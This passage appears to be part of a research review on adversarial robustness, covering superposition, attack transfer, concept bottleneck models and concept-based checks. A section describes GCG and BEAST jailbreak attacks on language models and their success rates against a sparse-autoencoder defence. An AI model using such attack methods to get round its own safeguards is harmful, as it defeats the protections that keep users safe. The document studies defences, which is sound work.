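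For the reverse test, Gorton and Lewis trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer concepts per dimension than standard ones trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between concepts was half as large in the robust network.

Both tests have complications. Making concepts rarer changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer concepts should make attacks harder, since fewer units pass a gradient to the attacker, and that their results therefore underestimate the effect of superposition. Their argument is reasonable for gradient attacks but hard to verify.

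A bigger concern is that measured interference depends on the scale of the weights, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If adversarial training only shortened every concept direction by 10%, measured interference would fall by 19%, even though the angles between the directions stayed the same. Shortening them by 29% would halve it. Gorton and Lewis found that robust and standard networks arranged their concepts in strikingly similar ways, which would also be the case if training had only shortened the directions. Comparing the angles alone would show how much of the reduction comes from a change in how the concepts are arranged.

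### Robust ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true concepts of a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the next test. They studied ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They call the architecture ResNet18, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, match a ResNet-50, so either the name or the widths must be wrong.

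Whether the SAEs could use 8, 16 or 32 concepts at a time, they reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition, because a layer with fewer concepts should be easier to reconstruct. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

Alternatively, robust networks may have fewer concepts active in each image. Suppose two layers each store two concepts in perpendicular directions, so neither layer has superposition. In the first layer, both concepts are always active, with strengths that vary independently, while in the second only one is active at a time. An SAE that can use only one concept at a time reconstructs the second layer perfectly and the first one badly. Reconstruction error can therefore differ between two layers with the same number of concepts at the same angles.

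This alternative is plausible because robust networks seem to ignore faint patterns, and every faint pattern a network represents adds variation for the SAE to reconstruct. Reconstructing the same layers with PCA, which never uses more directions than there are dimensions, would help test it. If PCA also did better on robust networks, at least part of the SAE result would come from simpler activity rather than less overlap.

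Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE concepts were active in clean and attacked images. PGD raised the average from 36 to 40 in the first layer, from 73 to 101 in the third group of layers, and from 126 to 351 in the last. They expected an increase because an attacker who relies on interference has to activate many concepts slightly.

The simpler FGSM attack raised the average number of active concepts in the last layer only from 126 to 128, though it also fools most standard networks, so a wrong answer doesn't seem to require many extra concepts. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the network has made a mistake, which could make all the activations larger. If a concept counts as active when its signal exceeds 0.5, for example, doubling every activation would raise a signal of 0.4 to 0.8 and switch the concept on without any interference. Comparing attacked images with clean ones whose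 activations are equally large would separate this effect from interference.

### Calculating the best attack

Stevinson and colleagues study the directions that a network uses to score its classes. These are rows of its last weight matrix, so they don't need an extraction method to find them. In their artificial task, every input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network computes the $m$-dimensional vector $h = W_e x$ and then the class scores $z_c = w_c^\top h$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ have to overlap.

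To turn an input of class $s$ into class $t$, an attacker has to raise $z_t - z_s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$$

This is the dot product of $\delta$ with a fixed vector, and for a given length it is largest when $\delta$ points along that vector. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\|W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)\|_2}$$

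In the trained networks, the evidence for a class enters $h$ along almost the same direction that the network later uses to score that class. The change in the evidence for class $c$ is then proportional to $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$, which depends only on the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them.

Suppose the five classes in the pentagon have evidence of 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so class 1 is correct. An attack that aims to make the network predict class 2 should change these values in the ratio −0.69 : 0.69 : 1.12 : 0 : −1.12. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are neither the source nor the target. A perturbation of length 0.27 gives evidence of 0.90, 0.40, 0.46, 0.30 and 0.14. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but it now scores 0.45 and class 2 scores 0.46, so the network predicts class 2.

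With perpendicular directions, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.49, which would bring the evidence for both classes to 0.65. Going any further would make class 2 the correct answer. A network that scores the evidence exactly has no adversarial examples, because its answer changes only when the correct answer does.

The experiments support this. When $m$ equalled $k$, none of the 1,000 attack attempts succeeded at any budget tested. An attack counted as successful only if the correct class, recalculated from the altered evidence, stayed the same. The table shows how accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.2 changes as the number of classes per dimension rises.

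| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 92.0% | Stevinson and colleagues |
| 2 | 75.8% | 87.2% | Stevinson and colleagues |
| 3 | 31.0% | 59.0% | Stevinson and colleagues |
| 4 | 11.1% | 33.5% | Stevinson and colleagues |

In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the inputs of that class unchanged. This is good evidence that the overlap itself determines which inputs an attacker uses.

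The formula closely matches PGD, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$ is the gradient of $z_t - z_s$, so PGD should find roughly this direction whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause. However, the match also held in a version with a non-linear output. Attacks that don't use exact gradients also moved towards the predicted direction, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for two such methods in the largest network.

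### Why attacks transfer

Overlap also offers an explanation of why an attack made for one network can fool another. If a second network has the same arrangement of directions but rotated by a matrix $Q$, its best perturbation is proportional to

$$(Q W_e)^\top (Q w_t - Q w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The two networks may have completely different weights, yet the same attack is optimal for both.

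The same attack can fail if the classes are arranged differently. Suppose a second network also uses a pentagon but places the classes around it in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. Class 1's neighbours are now 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 5. Raising the evidence for class 3 and lowering it for class 5 now favours class 1 over class 2. This exactly cancels the effect of the changes to classes 1 and 2, so the attack doesn't alter the difference between their scores.

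Stevinson and colleagues used the data to control how networks arranged the classes. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

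All these networks had learned the same task almost perfectly, so adversarial examples do not necessarily transfer between networks that solve the same problem from the same evidence. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that different networks share. The two accounts are compatible because a class score is a feature under their definition, and networks that arrange their concept directions differently compute different scores from the same evidence.

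Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights arranged their class directions similarly, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. Transformers pretrained on millions of other images spaced the ten classes about equally, in an order that varied from run to run. If the geometric account is right, attacks should transfer less between the pretrained transformers than between those trained from scratch.

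### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To vary superposition in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before the output of a vision transformer and trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they compared the perturbation's expected effect on each class score, estimated from the gradient at the original image, with the overlap $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$. They left out $s$ and $t$, which would match in any case.

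The table shows the average correlation between the lists. It also shows the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, on images attacked with a budget of 2/255 and on images with common corruptions such as blur.

| Width of the layer | Correlation | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | Stevinson and colleagues |
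| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | Stevinson and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | Stevinson and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | Stevinson and colleagues |

The correlation also fell with width on three other image datasets and in two other architectures, though on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 0.61 to 0.34. The correlation can be high without a narrow layer, because strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. As weight decay reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

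Part of this correlation follows from how the lists are defined. The class scores are linear in the narrow layer, so the first list equals $w_c^\top \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the shift that the perturbation should cause in that layer. Both lists therefore project a vector onto the same class directions. In two dimensions, a shift that turns class $s$ into class $t$ almost inevitably points roughly along $w_t - w_s$, which makes the lists agree. The correlation is evidence that interference spreads an attack's effects to other classes, but not that the attack succeeds because of interference.

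Accuracy under attack is more direct evidence on that question, and it hardly changes with width. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the class directions can be nearly perpendicular, yet the transformer is about as vulnerable as with two. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images does depend on width. But the figures also suggest that overlap between class directions in the last layer is not the main reason these transformers are vulnerable.

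Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment changed only the end of the network. The accuracies are also all so low that a real difference might not show, so a smaller perturbation budget would be a fairer test. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most in networks with little capacity, since an attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

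### Counting effective concepts

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on more kinds of network than Gorton and Lewis did, and with a different measure. They train an SAE on a layer and calculate each concept's share of the total activity over many inputs:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

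where $z_{i,s}$ is the activity of concept $i$ on input $s$. The number of effective concepts is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four concepts have equal shares of the activity, $F = 4$. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective concepts than units. In small networks whose true concepts were known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

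Adversarial training lowered the number of effective concepts in some cases and raised it in others. On small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, it lowered the number by up to 60% when networks had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled it when there were only two. The clothing images, the harder of the two sets, shifted the results towards fewer concepts. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost effective concepts on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

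Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 removed up to half of the effective concepts in ResNet-18's early layers, changed the middle layers little, and increased the number in the deep layers up to fourfold. The increase disappeared when Bereska and colleagues reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They distinguish a regime of scarcity, in which a hard task or a small network forces adversarial training to remove concepts, from one of abundance, in which a network has room to add concepts that help it resist attacks.

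Some results don't fit this division. With three classes, moderate adversarial training often raised the number of effective concepts and stronger training lowered it. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective concepts with two classes than with three. Bereska and colleagues list these patterns as unexplained.

Their statistics also combine clean and attacked inputs, and the attacks get stronger along with the training. If attacks activate extra concepts, as Gorton and Lewis found in a standard network, part of an increase could come from the attacked inputs rather than from what the network has learned. Separate trends for clean inputs would show whether this is the case.

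A larger $F$ doesn't necessarily mean more overlap either. A layer of 512 units could go from 100 to 400 effective concepts and still keep them all perpendicular. $F$ measures how evenly a layer spreads its activity over concepts, not the angles between them. $F$ also depends on the SAE. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the dictionary got larger, because the SAE split single concepts into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the counts only to compare networks analysed with the same settings.

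### Whether the results conflict

Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition, while Bereska and colleagues conclude that it sometimes increases it. The studies measured superposition differently, as the table shows.

| Study | What it measured | Networks | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Squared weights per hidden unit | Small networks that rebuild 100 concepts | Decrease |
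| Gorton and Lewis | SAE reconstruction error | ImageNet classifiers | Decrease |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective concepts | Small networks or hard tasks | Mostly a decrease |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective concepts | Large networks or easy tasks | Mostly an increase |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Overlap of class directions | Artificial tasks and image classifiers | Not tested |

One layer can have both a lower reconstruction error and more effective concepts than another. Suppose a layer has eight equally common concepts that are never active at the same time. Its $F$ is 8, and an SAE limited to one concept at a time reconstructs it perfectly. A layer with two concepts that are always active together, with varying strengths, has an $F$ of at most 2, but the same SAE reconstructs it with a larger error. If adversarial training turned the second layer into the first, Gorton and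 Lewis would report less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues would report more.

The tasks also differ. Telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart is much harder than any task Bereska and colleagues tested, so their account might predict a loss of concepts there, as Gorton and Lewis found. But capacity also matters in that account, and a ResNet-50 is much larger than a ResNet-18. The comparison is harder because the architecture in Gorton and Lewis's study is unclear. Calculating both measures on the same networks would be the simplest way to find out whether the findings really conflict.

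Shi and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion in their review of the three studies. Controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, but nobody has shown how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks or whether vulnerability requires it. They add that the clearest experiment, in which attacks stopped working once a layer had one dimension per class, gave the network more capacity rather than removing overlap from a layer of fixed width.

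The missing experiment would reduce overlap without changing the width or using adversarial training, and measure robust accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, might reduce overlap. Bereska and colleagues found that it lowered the number of effective concepts by up to 50%. But it also lowered accuracy in their test, so the comparison would need a standard network with equally low accuracy. A training penalty on the overlap between class directions would target overlap more directly, but it would affect only the last layer.

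### What overlap implies about robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to features that are easy to reverse, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents features. They argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that determine the network's answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

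Much of this difference comes from two meanings of "feature". Ilyas and colleagues call any function of the input a feature, including the reading of concept 1 in the pentagon, $x_1 + 0.31x_2 - 0.81x_3 - 0.81x_4 + 0.31x_5$. The extra terms make that reading less robust than $x_1$ alone, as with $x_1 + 5x_2$ in the earlier example. Stevinson and colleagues would call $x_1$ the feature and the rest interference. Elhage and colleagues considered the broader definition but found it a poor fit, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two features.

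The accounts differ more in their predictions for the experiment with fixed wrong labels, in which a network trained on attacked images learned to classify real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from attacks because they contain interfering combinations of useful signals. This doesn't obviously follow from the geometry. In the pentagon example, the attack towards class 2 adds more evidence for class 3 than for class 2, and class 1 still has the most. Training a network to label such inputs "class 2" would do little to teach it the correct rule. Running the experiment on the small artificial networks would show whether interference alone can produce the result.

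The increases that Bereska and colleagues found could instead mean that some networks become robust by learning additional concepts. The researchers suggest that richer, more human-like concepts might replace shortcuts that people can't interpret. Counting concepts isn't enough to confirm this, because we would still not know what the new concepts are or whether they survive an attack. The researchers propose training one SAE jointly on a standard and a robust network, which would show whether the robust network replaces the fragile concepts or keeps them and adds others.

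## Whether making a network decide through concepts makes it more robust

If robust networks are robust because of the concepts they use, a network that must base its answers on well-chosen concepts should resist attacks better than one that can use anything in the image. Researchers can test this directly by building such networks, and most tests use the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020.

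### How a concept bottleneck works

A CBM has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "yellow beak" or "striped wing". An answer layer $h$ then computes the class from these scores alone, so the output is $h(g(x))$. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the class. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

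$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in predicting the class $y_i$ of image $i$, $L_C$ measures the error in predicting its concept label $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept error. Sequential training first fits $g$ to the concept labels and then fits $h$ to the scores $g$ produces, so the class labels don't affect how $g$ learns the concepts.

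Neither method rewards robust concepts. The concept predictor is an ordinary image classifier with more labels, and it can predict "yellow beak" from any pattern, however faint, that tends to accompany yellow beaks. This is easy on the usual dataset, CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, explain that researchers usually give every bird of a species the same 112 concept labels. A bird can then have a label for its belly even if the photograph doesn't show it, and any non-robust feature that identifies the species also predicts all its concept labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe an experiment in which CBMs still gave values for concepts after the researchers covered the relevant part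 of the image.

### Comparisons with ordinary classifiers

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid et al., 2024) compared CBMs with standard networks of the same architecture, including the narrow layer in the middle. The standard networks had no concept labels, so any difference comes from the labels.

Before adversarial training, sequential CBMs did best under stronger PGD attacks. On handwritten digits with extra labels such as "curved lines", the sequential CBM beat the standard network by 3.67 percentage points at attack budgets above 0.1. On CUB, the standard network was more accurate on unaltered images and at budgets up to 0.001. At 0.005 (about 1.3/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the sequential CBM led the standard network by 10.7 points and the joint CBM by 9.03.

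Adversarial training reversed the result on CUB, with the standard network outperforming both CBMs by about 9 points. It also did better at perturbation budgets it hadn't trained on and under two other attacks, C&W and DeepFool. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a standard network adapts more easily because it isn't confined to a fixed set of concepts.

Part of the earlier advantage may also come from how the networks were tested. Rasheed and colleagues attacked the networks that had no adversarial training only with PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. Concept scores very close to 0 or 1 can shrink this gradient, so PGD can miss changes to the input that would cause a wrong answer. AutoAttack, which includes a method that needs no gradients, would be a better test.

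Rasheed and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for CBMs. They measure vulnerability by the length of the gradient of the output, which the chain rule splits into a factor for $g$ and a factor for $h$. They expect the product to be smaller in a CBM because $g$ discards irrelevant variation. But the same formula applies to their standard networks, which have the same two parts, and it doesn't show which product is smaller. If a small change in a pixel changes one of the scores $g$ produces by 10 times as much, and $h$ doubles that change, the output changes by 20 times as much in either kind of network.

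Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, changed the content of images instead of individual pixels. They used an image generator with a built-in concept layer, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They either shifted the random numbers slightly or switched some concepts between present and absent, then generated the new picture and checked whether each classifier changed its answer. Both classifiers were built on the same ResNet-50, and the CBM got its concept scores by projecting the ResNet-50's activations onto concept directions.

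On CUB, with 15 concepts, the CBM changed its answer slightly more often than the standard classifier at every strength tested. With one concept switched, the rates were 45.0% for the CBM and 42.7% for the classifier. With five switched, they were 80.1% and 77.7%, the only difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, small changes had almost no effect. The table shows how often the answers changed when the largest number of concepts tested was switched. The first 18 concepts came with the dataset, and a language model proposed the rest.

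| Concepts in the list | Standard classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.22% | 6.13% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more concepts do not steadily improve robustness. The standard classifier doesn't use the concept list, yet its rate varies much more between rows than the two classifiers' rates differ within a row. The length of the list therefore seems to affect the rates mainly by changing the pictures, since the generator also uses the list and makes different alterations when the list changes.

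Deliberate attacks through the generator gave a mixed result on CUB. The CBM was more robust when the attacker shifted the random numbers and less robust when the attacker switched concepts. Zhang and colleagues also calculated guarantees using randomized smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the generator's random numbers, the answer provably stays the same for any shift shorter than

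$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two most common answers and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and shares of 90% and 5%, $R$ is about 0.15. The standard classifier generally had the larger guaranteed radius on CUB.

These figures don't measure robustness in the usual sense, because a changed answer isn't always a mistake. If the generator turns a black wing white, the bird may really look like another species. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests do not replace tests with pixel perturbations. A large difference is also unlikely because the CBM inherits any weaknesses of the shared ResNet-50.

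### Changing the concepts but not the answer

A CBM can fail even when its answer is correct. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) looked for small perturbations that change the concept predictions without changing the answer. In one example, perturbing a knee X-ray left the network's grade for arthritis severity unchanged but sharply raised its prediction for bone spurs, which could lead a doctor to treat a problem that doesn't exist.

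Such attacks are possible because many combinations of concepts lead to the same classification. Suppose a network classifies an image as a goldfinch if at least two of three concepts are present. If an image has all three, an attack can remove any one of them without changing the classification. With 112 concepts, far more such changes are possible.

The table shows how often an attack erased a concept that the network had detected. For the X-rays, whose concepts are measurements, it shows how often the value changed by more than a set amount. In hybrid training, the concept predictor learns alone for the first half and together with the answer layer for the second.

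| Training | Handwritten digits | CUB | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with attacked images | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with attacked images | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4% of the concepts in a joint CBM. Concepts can therefore look stable under ordinary attacks even if they are vulnerable to attacks that target them.

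For the last two rows, Sinha and colleagues used adversarial training with perturbations aimed at the concept predictions instead of the answer. This protected the concepts much better than the choice between joint and sequential training did. So the researchers had to train the concepts to be robust, because the bottleneck alone did not make them so. The table does not show whether the answers also became harder to attack.

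These results are compatible with the advantage Rasheed and colleagues found for sequential CBMs, because that study measured the accuracy of the answers. In both studies, sequential training was more robust than joint training, at least without attacked images. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts more likely to become spuriously correlated with the answer.

### Changing the answer but not the concepts

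Opsahl and Antun instead tried to change the network's answer without changing any of its concept predictions. Their method runs PGD against the answer and checks at each step whether a concept prediction is about to change. If so, it cancels or partly reverses the pixel changes responsible. The table shows how often this succeeded. ConceptShapes is a set of artificial pictures of shapes that they made for such tests.

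| Images | Attack that protects the concepts | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The CUB figure is the highest but also the least informative, because the network had hardly learned the concepts. About half of the images had 15 or more wrong concept predictions, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. On ConceptShapes the networks did learn the concepts, and the attack still worked on roughly a third of the images. Ordinary PGD did almost as well there without any attempt to protect the concepts. (Opsahl and Antun also designed hybrid networks that can bypass the concepts, but they attacked only the plain CBM.)

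This gap exists because people treat a concept as either present or absent, while the answer layer uses its exact score. Suppose a concept counts as present if its score is above 0.5, and the network answers "goldfinch" if two scores add up to more than 1.3. With scores of 0.9 and 0.9, the answer is "goldfinch". An attack that lowers both to 0.6 changes the answer, although both concepts still count as present.

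If the answer layer received only yes-or-no readings, this attack would be impossible, because the same readings would always produce the same answer. An attacker would have to push at least one concept across its threshold, and a person could then see which one had changed. Sinha and colleagues' attacks suggest that pushing a concept across its threshold isn't hard. Exact scores also let a network pass on information unrelated to the named concepts, a problem called concept leakage. Sinha and Zhang describe it as the most fundamental drawback of CBMs trained with concept labels.

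### Strengthening the answer layer

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tried to make a CBM robust by changing how the answer depends on the concepts. If the answer layer is linear, the smallest change in the concept scores $c$ that makes class $t$ tie with the correct class $y$ has length

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{(w_y - w_t)^\top c + b_y - b_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the weights for the two classes and $b_y$ and $b_t$ are constants. The numerator is the lead of the correct class. Sridhar's training method, SPECTRA, adds the term $-\lambda_s \log(1 + \|\delta\|^2)$ to the loss, which rewards a larger distance. The experiments used 15 bird species from CUB and 312 concepts.

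| Strength $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

No single setting achieved both results that the abstract combines, an increase in distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and a loss of accuracy of only 2.2%. The network with a distance of about 4,250 lost more than 10 points of accuracy, and the one that lost about 2 points had a distance of 14.3.

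The largest distances cannot be right under Sridhar's definition. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of scores can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. A network that is right about 61.6% of the time on 15 species cannot give every list the same answer. Moving between lists with different answers crosses a decision boundary, so the nearest boundary is never more than 17.7 away. Even a distance of 14.3 would mean that images with different answers typically differ completely on about 204 of the 312 concepts. One possible cause is that Sridhar's algorithm by default solves for the margins against all other classes at once, which can give a much larger change than the smallest one that would change the answer.

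A correct increase in this distance wouldn't guarantee robustness to pixel changes either. If the concept scores can move at most $L$ times as far as the image does, an attacker has to change the image by at least $\|\delta\|/L$. SPECTRA does not limit $L$ for the concept predictor, so training could double both $\|\delta\|$ and $L$ and leave this minimum unchanged. Sridhar shows two attacked photographs on which SPECTRA still gave the correct answer, but reports no robust accuracy for pixel attacks.

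### Inserting a sparse autoencoder into a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts concepts without labels, so researchers can add a bottleneck of these concepts to an already trained network. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with language models without retraining them. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so everything the later layers received had to pass through a few active concepts.

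The attacks were jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose 20 tokens to append to the request. These tokens are plainly visible, unlike the changes in an adversarial example with a small budget.

Saiyed and colleagues report up to five times fewer successful jailbreaks. They tested attacks adapted to the defence by letting GCG optimize its tokens on the model with the SAE in place. The table shows what share of about 218 harmful requests succeeded.

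| Model | No SAE, adapted attack | SAE, adapted attack | SAE, attack made without the SAE | SAE, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 23.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 38.1% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 41.5% | 38.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 14.2% | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 5.5% | 18.1% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

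The average success rate of adapted attacks fell from 59.4% to 23.2%, a factor of about 2.6. But on both Llama models with an SAE, the adapted attack did worse than the plain request. An attacker could leave out the extra tokens, so these low figures show only that GCG failed to find good ones. Taking the most successful of the three options for each model gives an average of about 27%, compared with 58.5% without an SAE, so the defence roughly halves the success rate.

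GCG may fail because the SAE makes gradients less useful. An SAE sets most of its entries to zero, and a small change in the input has no effect on an entry that is clearly at zero. The attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient that a different token would switch the entry on. Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't hide gradients, since they pass through the SAE, but gradients can pass through and still carry no information about most of its entries. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's final loss was 31% higher with the SAE, which could mean either that the model is more robust or that the gradients are less useful.

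An attack that doesn't use gradients could settle this, and Saiyed and colleagues tried one called BEAST. Adapted BEAST attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time without the SAE and 9.8% with it. However, plain requests succeeded 30.9% of the time without the SAE and 16.0% with it, so BEAST did worse than no attack in both cases. Longer GCG attacks would be another check. When Saiyed and colleagues optimized tokens with the SAE and used them on the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, tripling the number of steps raised the success rate from 24% to 64%. They don't report how the longer attacks did on the protected model, which the tokens were optimized to attack.

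The protection also depended on the SAE's sparsity and position. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks designed against the model without the SAE succeeded against the protected model 0.9% of the time when about 11 concepts were active at once, and 21.2% when 310 were. They succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with one at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues recommend middle layers, because SAEs at very early layers made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests even without an attack. Because these attacks were all designed without the SAE, the comparisons don't show which setting best resists an attacker who adapts to it.

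It is also unclear whether the concepts or the bottleneck itself reduced jailbreaks. A sparser SAE reconstructs activations less accurately, and any distortion might disrupt tokens that an attacker tuned precisely to the original model. Saiyed and colleagues report no comparison with a bottleneck that isn't based on concepts. Possible controls include adding random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error, or using PCA with the same error. If these reduced jailbreaks as much as the SAE did, the concepts would not explain the reduction. Measuring performance on ordinary tasks would also help, because a model that can no longer give coherent instructions would give fewer harmful ones too.

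Passing activations through sparse concepts is not a general defence, since most attacked images still fooled CLIP when researchers tried it there.

### Checking the answer against concepts

Another approach is to let the network answer freely and reject answers that don't fit its concepts. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) automates this check. It defines a concept as whatever one group of classes shares and the other classes lack, so nobody has to name or label it. If the classes are cats, dogs and zebras, one concept is what cats and dogs share but zebras lack, another is what cats and zebras share but dogs lack, and so on. An additional output layer learns to detect these concepts from the network's activations.

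An answer $\hat{y}$ passes if enough of the $M$ detected concepts match those of the predicted class:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{c}_i = c_i^{\hat{y}}\big] \ge t$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is 1 if the layer detects concept $i$ and 0 otherwise, $c_i^{\hat{y}}$ is the value expected for the predicted class, and $t$ is a threshold. Suppose an attack makes the network classify a cat as a dog, while the additional layer still detects cat–dog and cat–zebra but not dog–zebra. A dog should have cat–dog and dog–zebra but not cat–zebra. Only one of the three concepts matches, so the prediction fails at any threshold above 1/3.

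| Dataset | Unaltered images that fail | FGSM detected | DeepFool detected | C&W detected | PGD detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 98% | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16% | 50% | 45% | 49% | 50% |

Some of the rejections of unaltered images are useful, because the network made more mistakes on the rejected images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 93% of the unaltered images that passed the check and 48% of those that failed. On CIFAR-100, however, about half of the attacks passed, even though the attacker did not try to evade the check.

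Nanda and colleagues also adapted PGD to change the class and the concepts together. In their CIFAR-10 examples, the perturbations that passed the check were visible. This suggests that the check makes attacks harder, but a single adapted attack is weak evidence, because later attacks have often lowered the robust accuracy of other defences.

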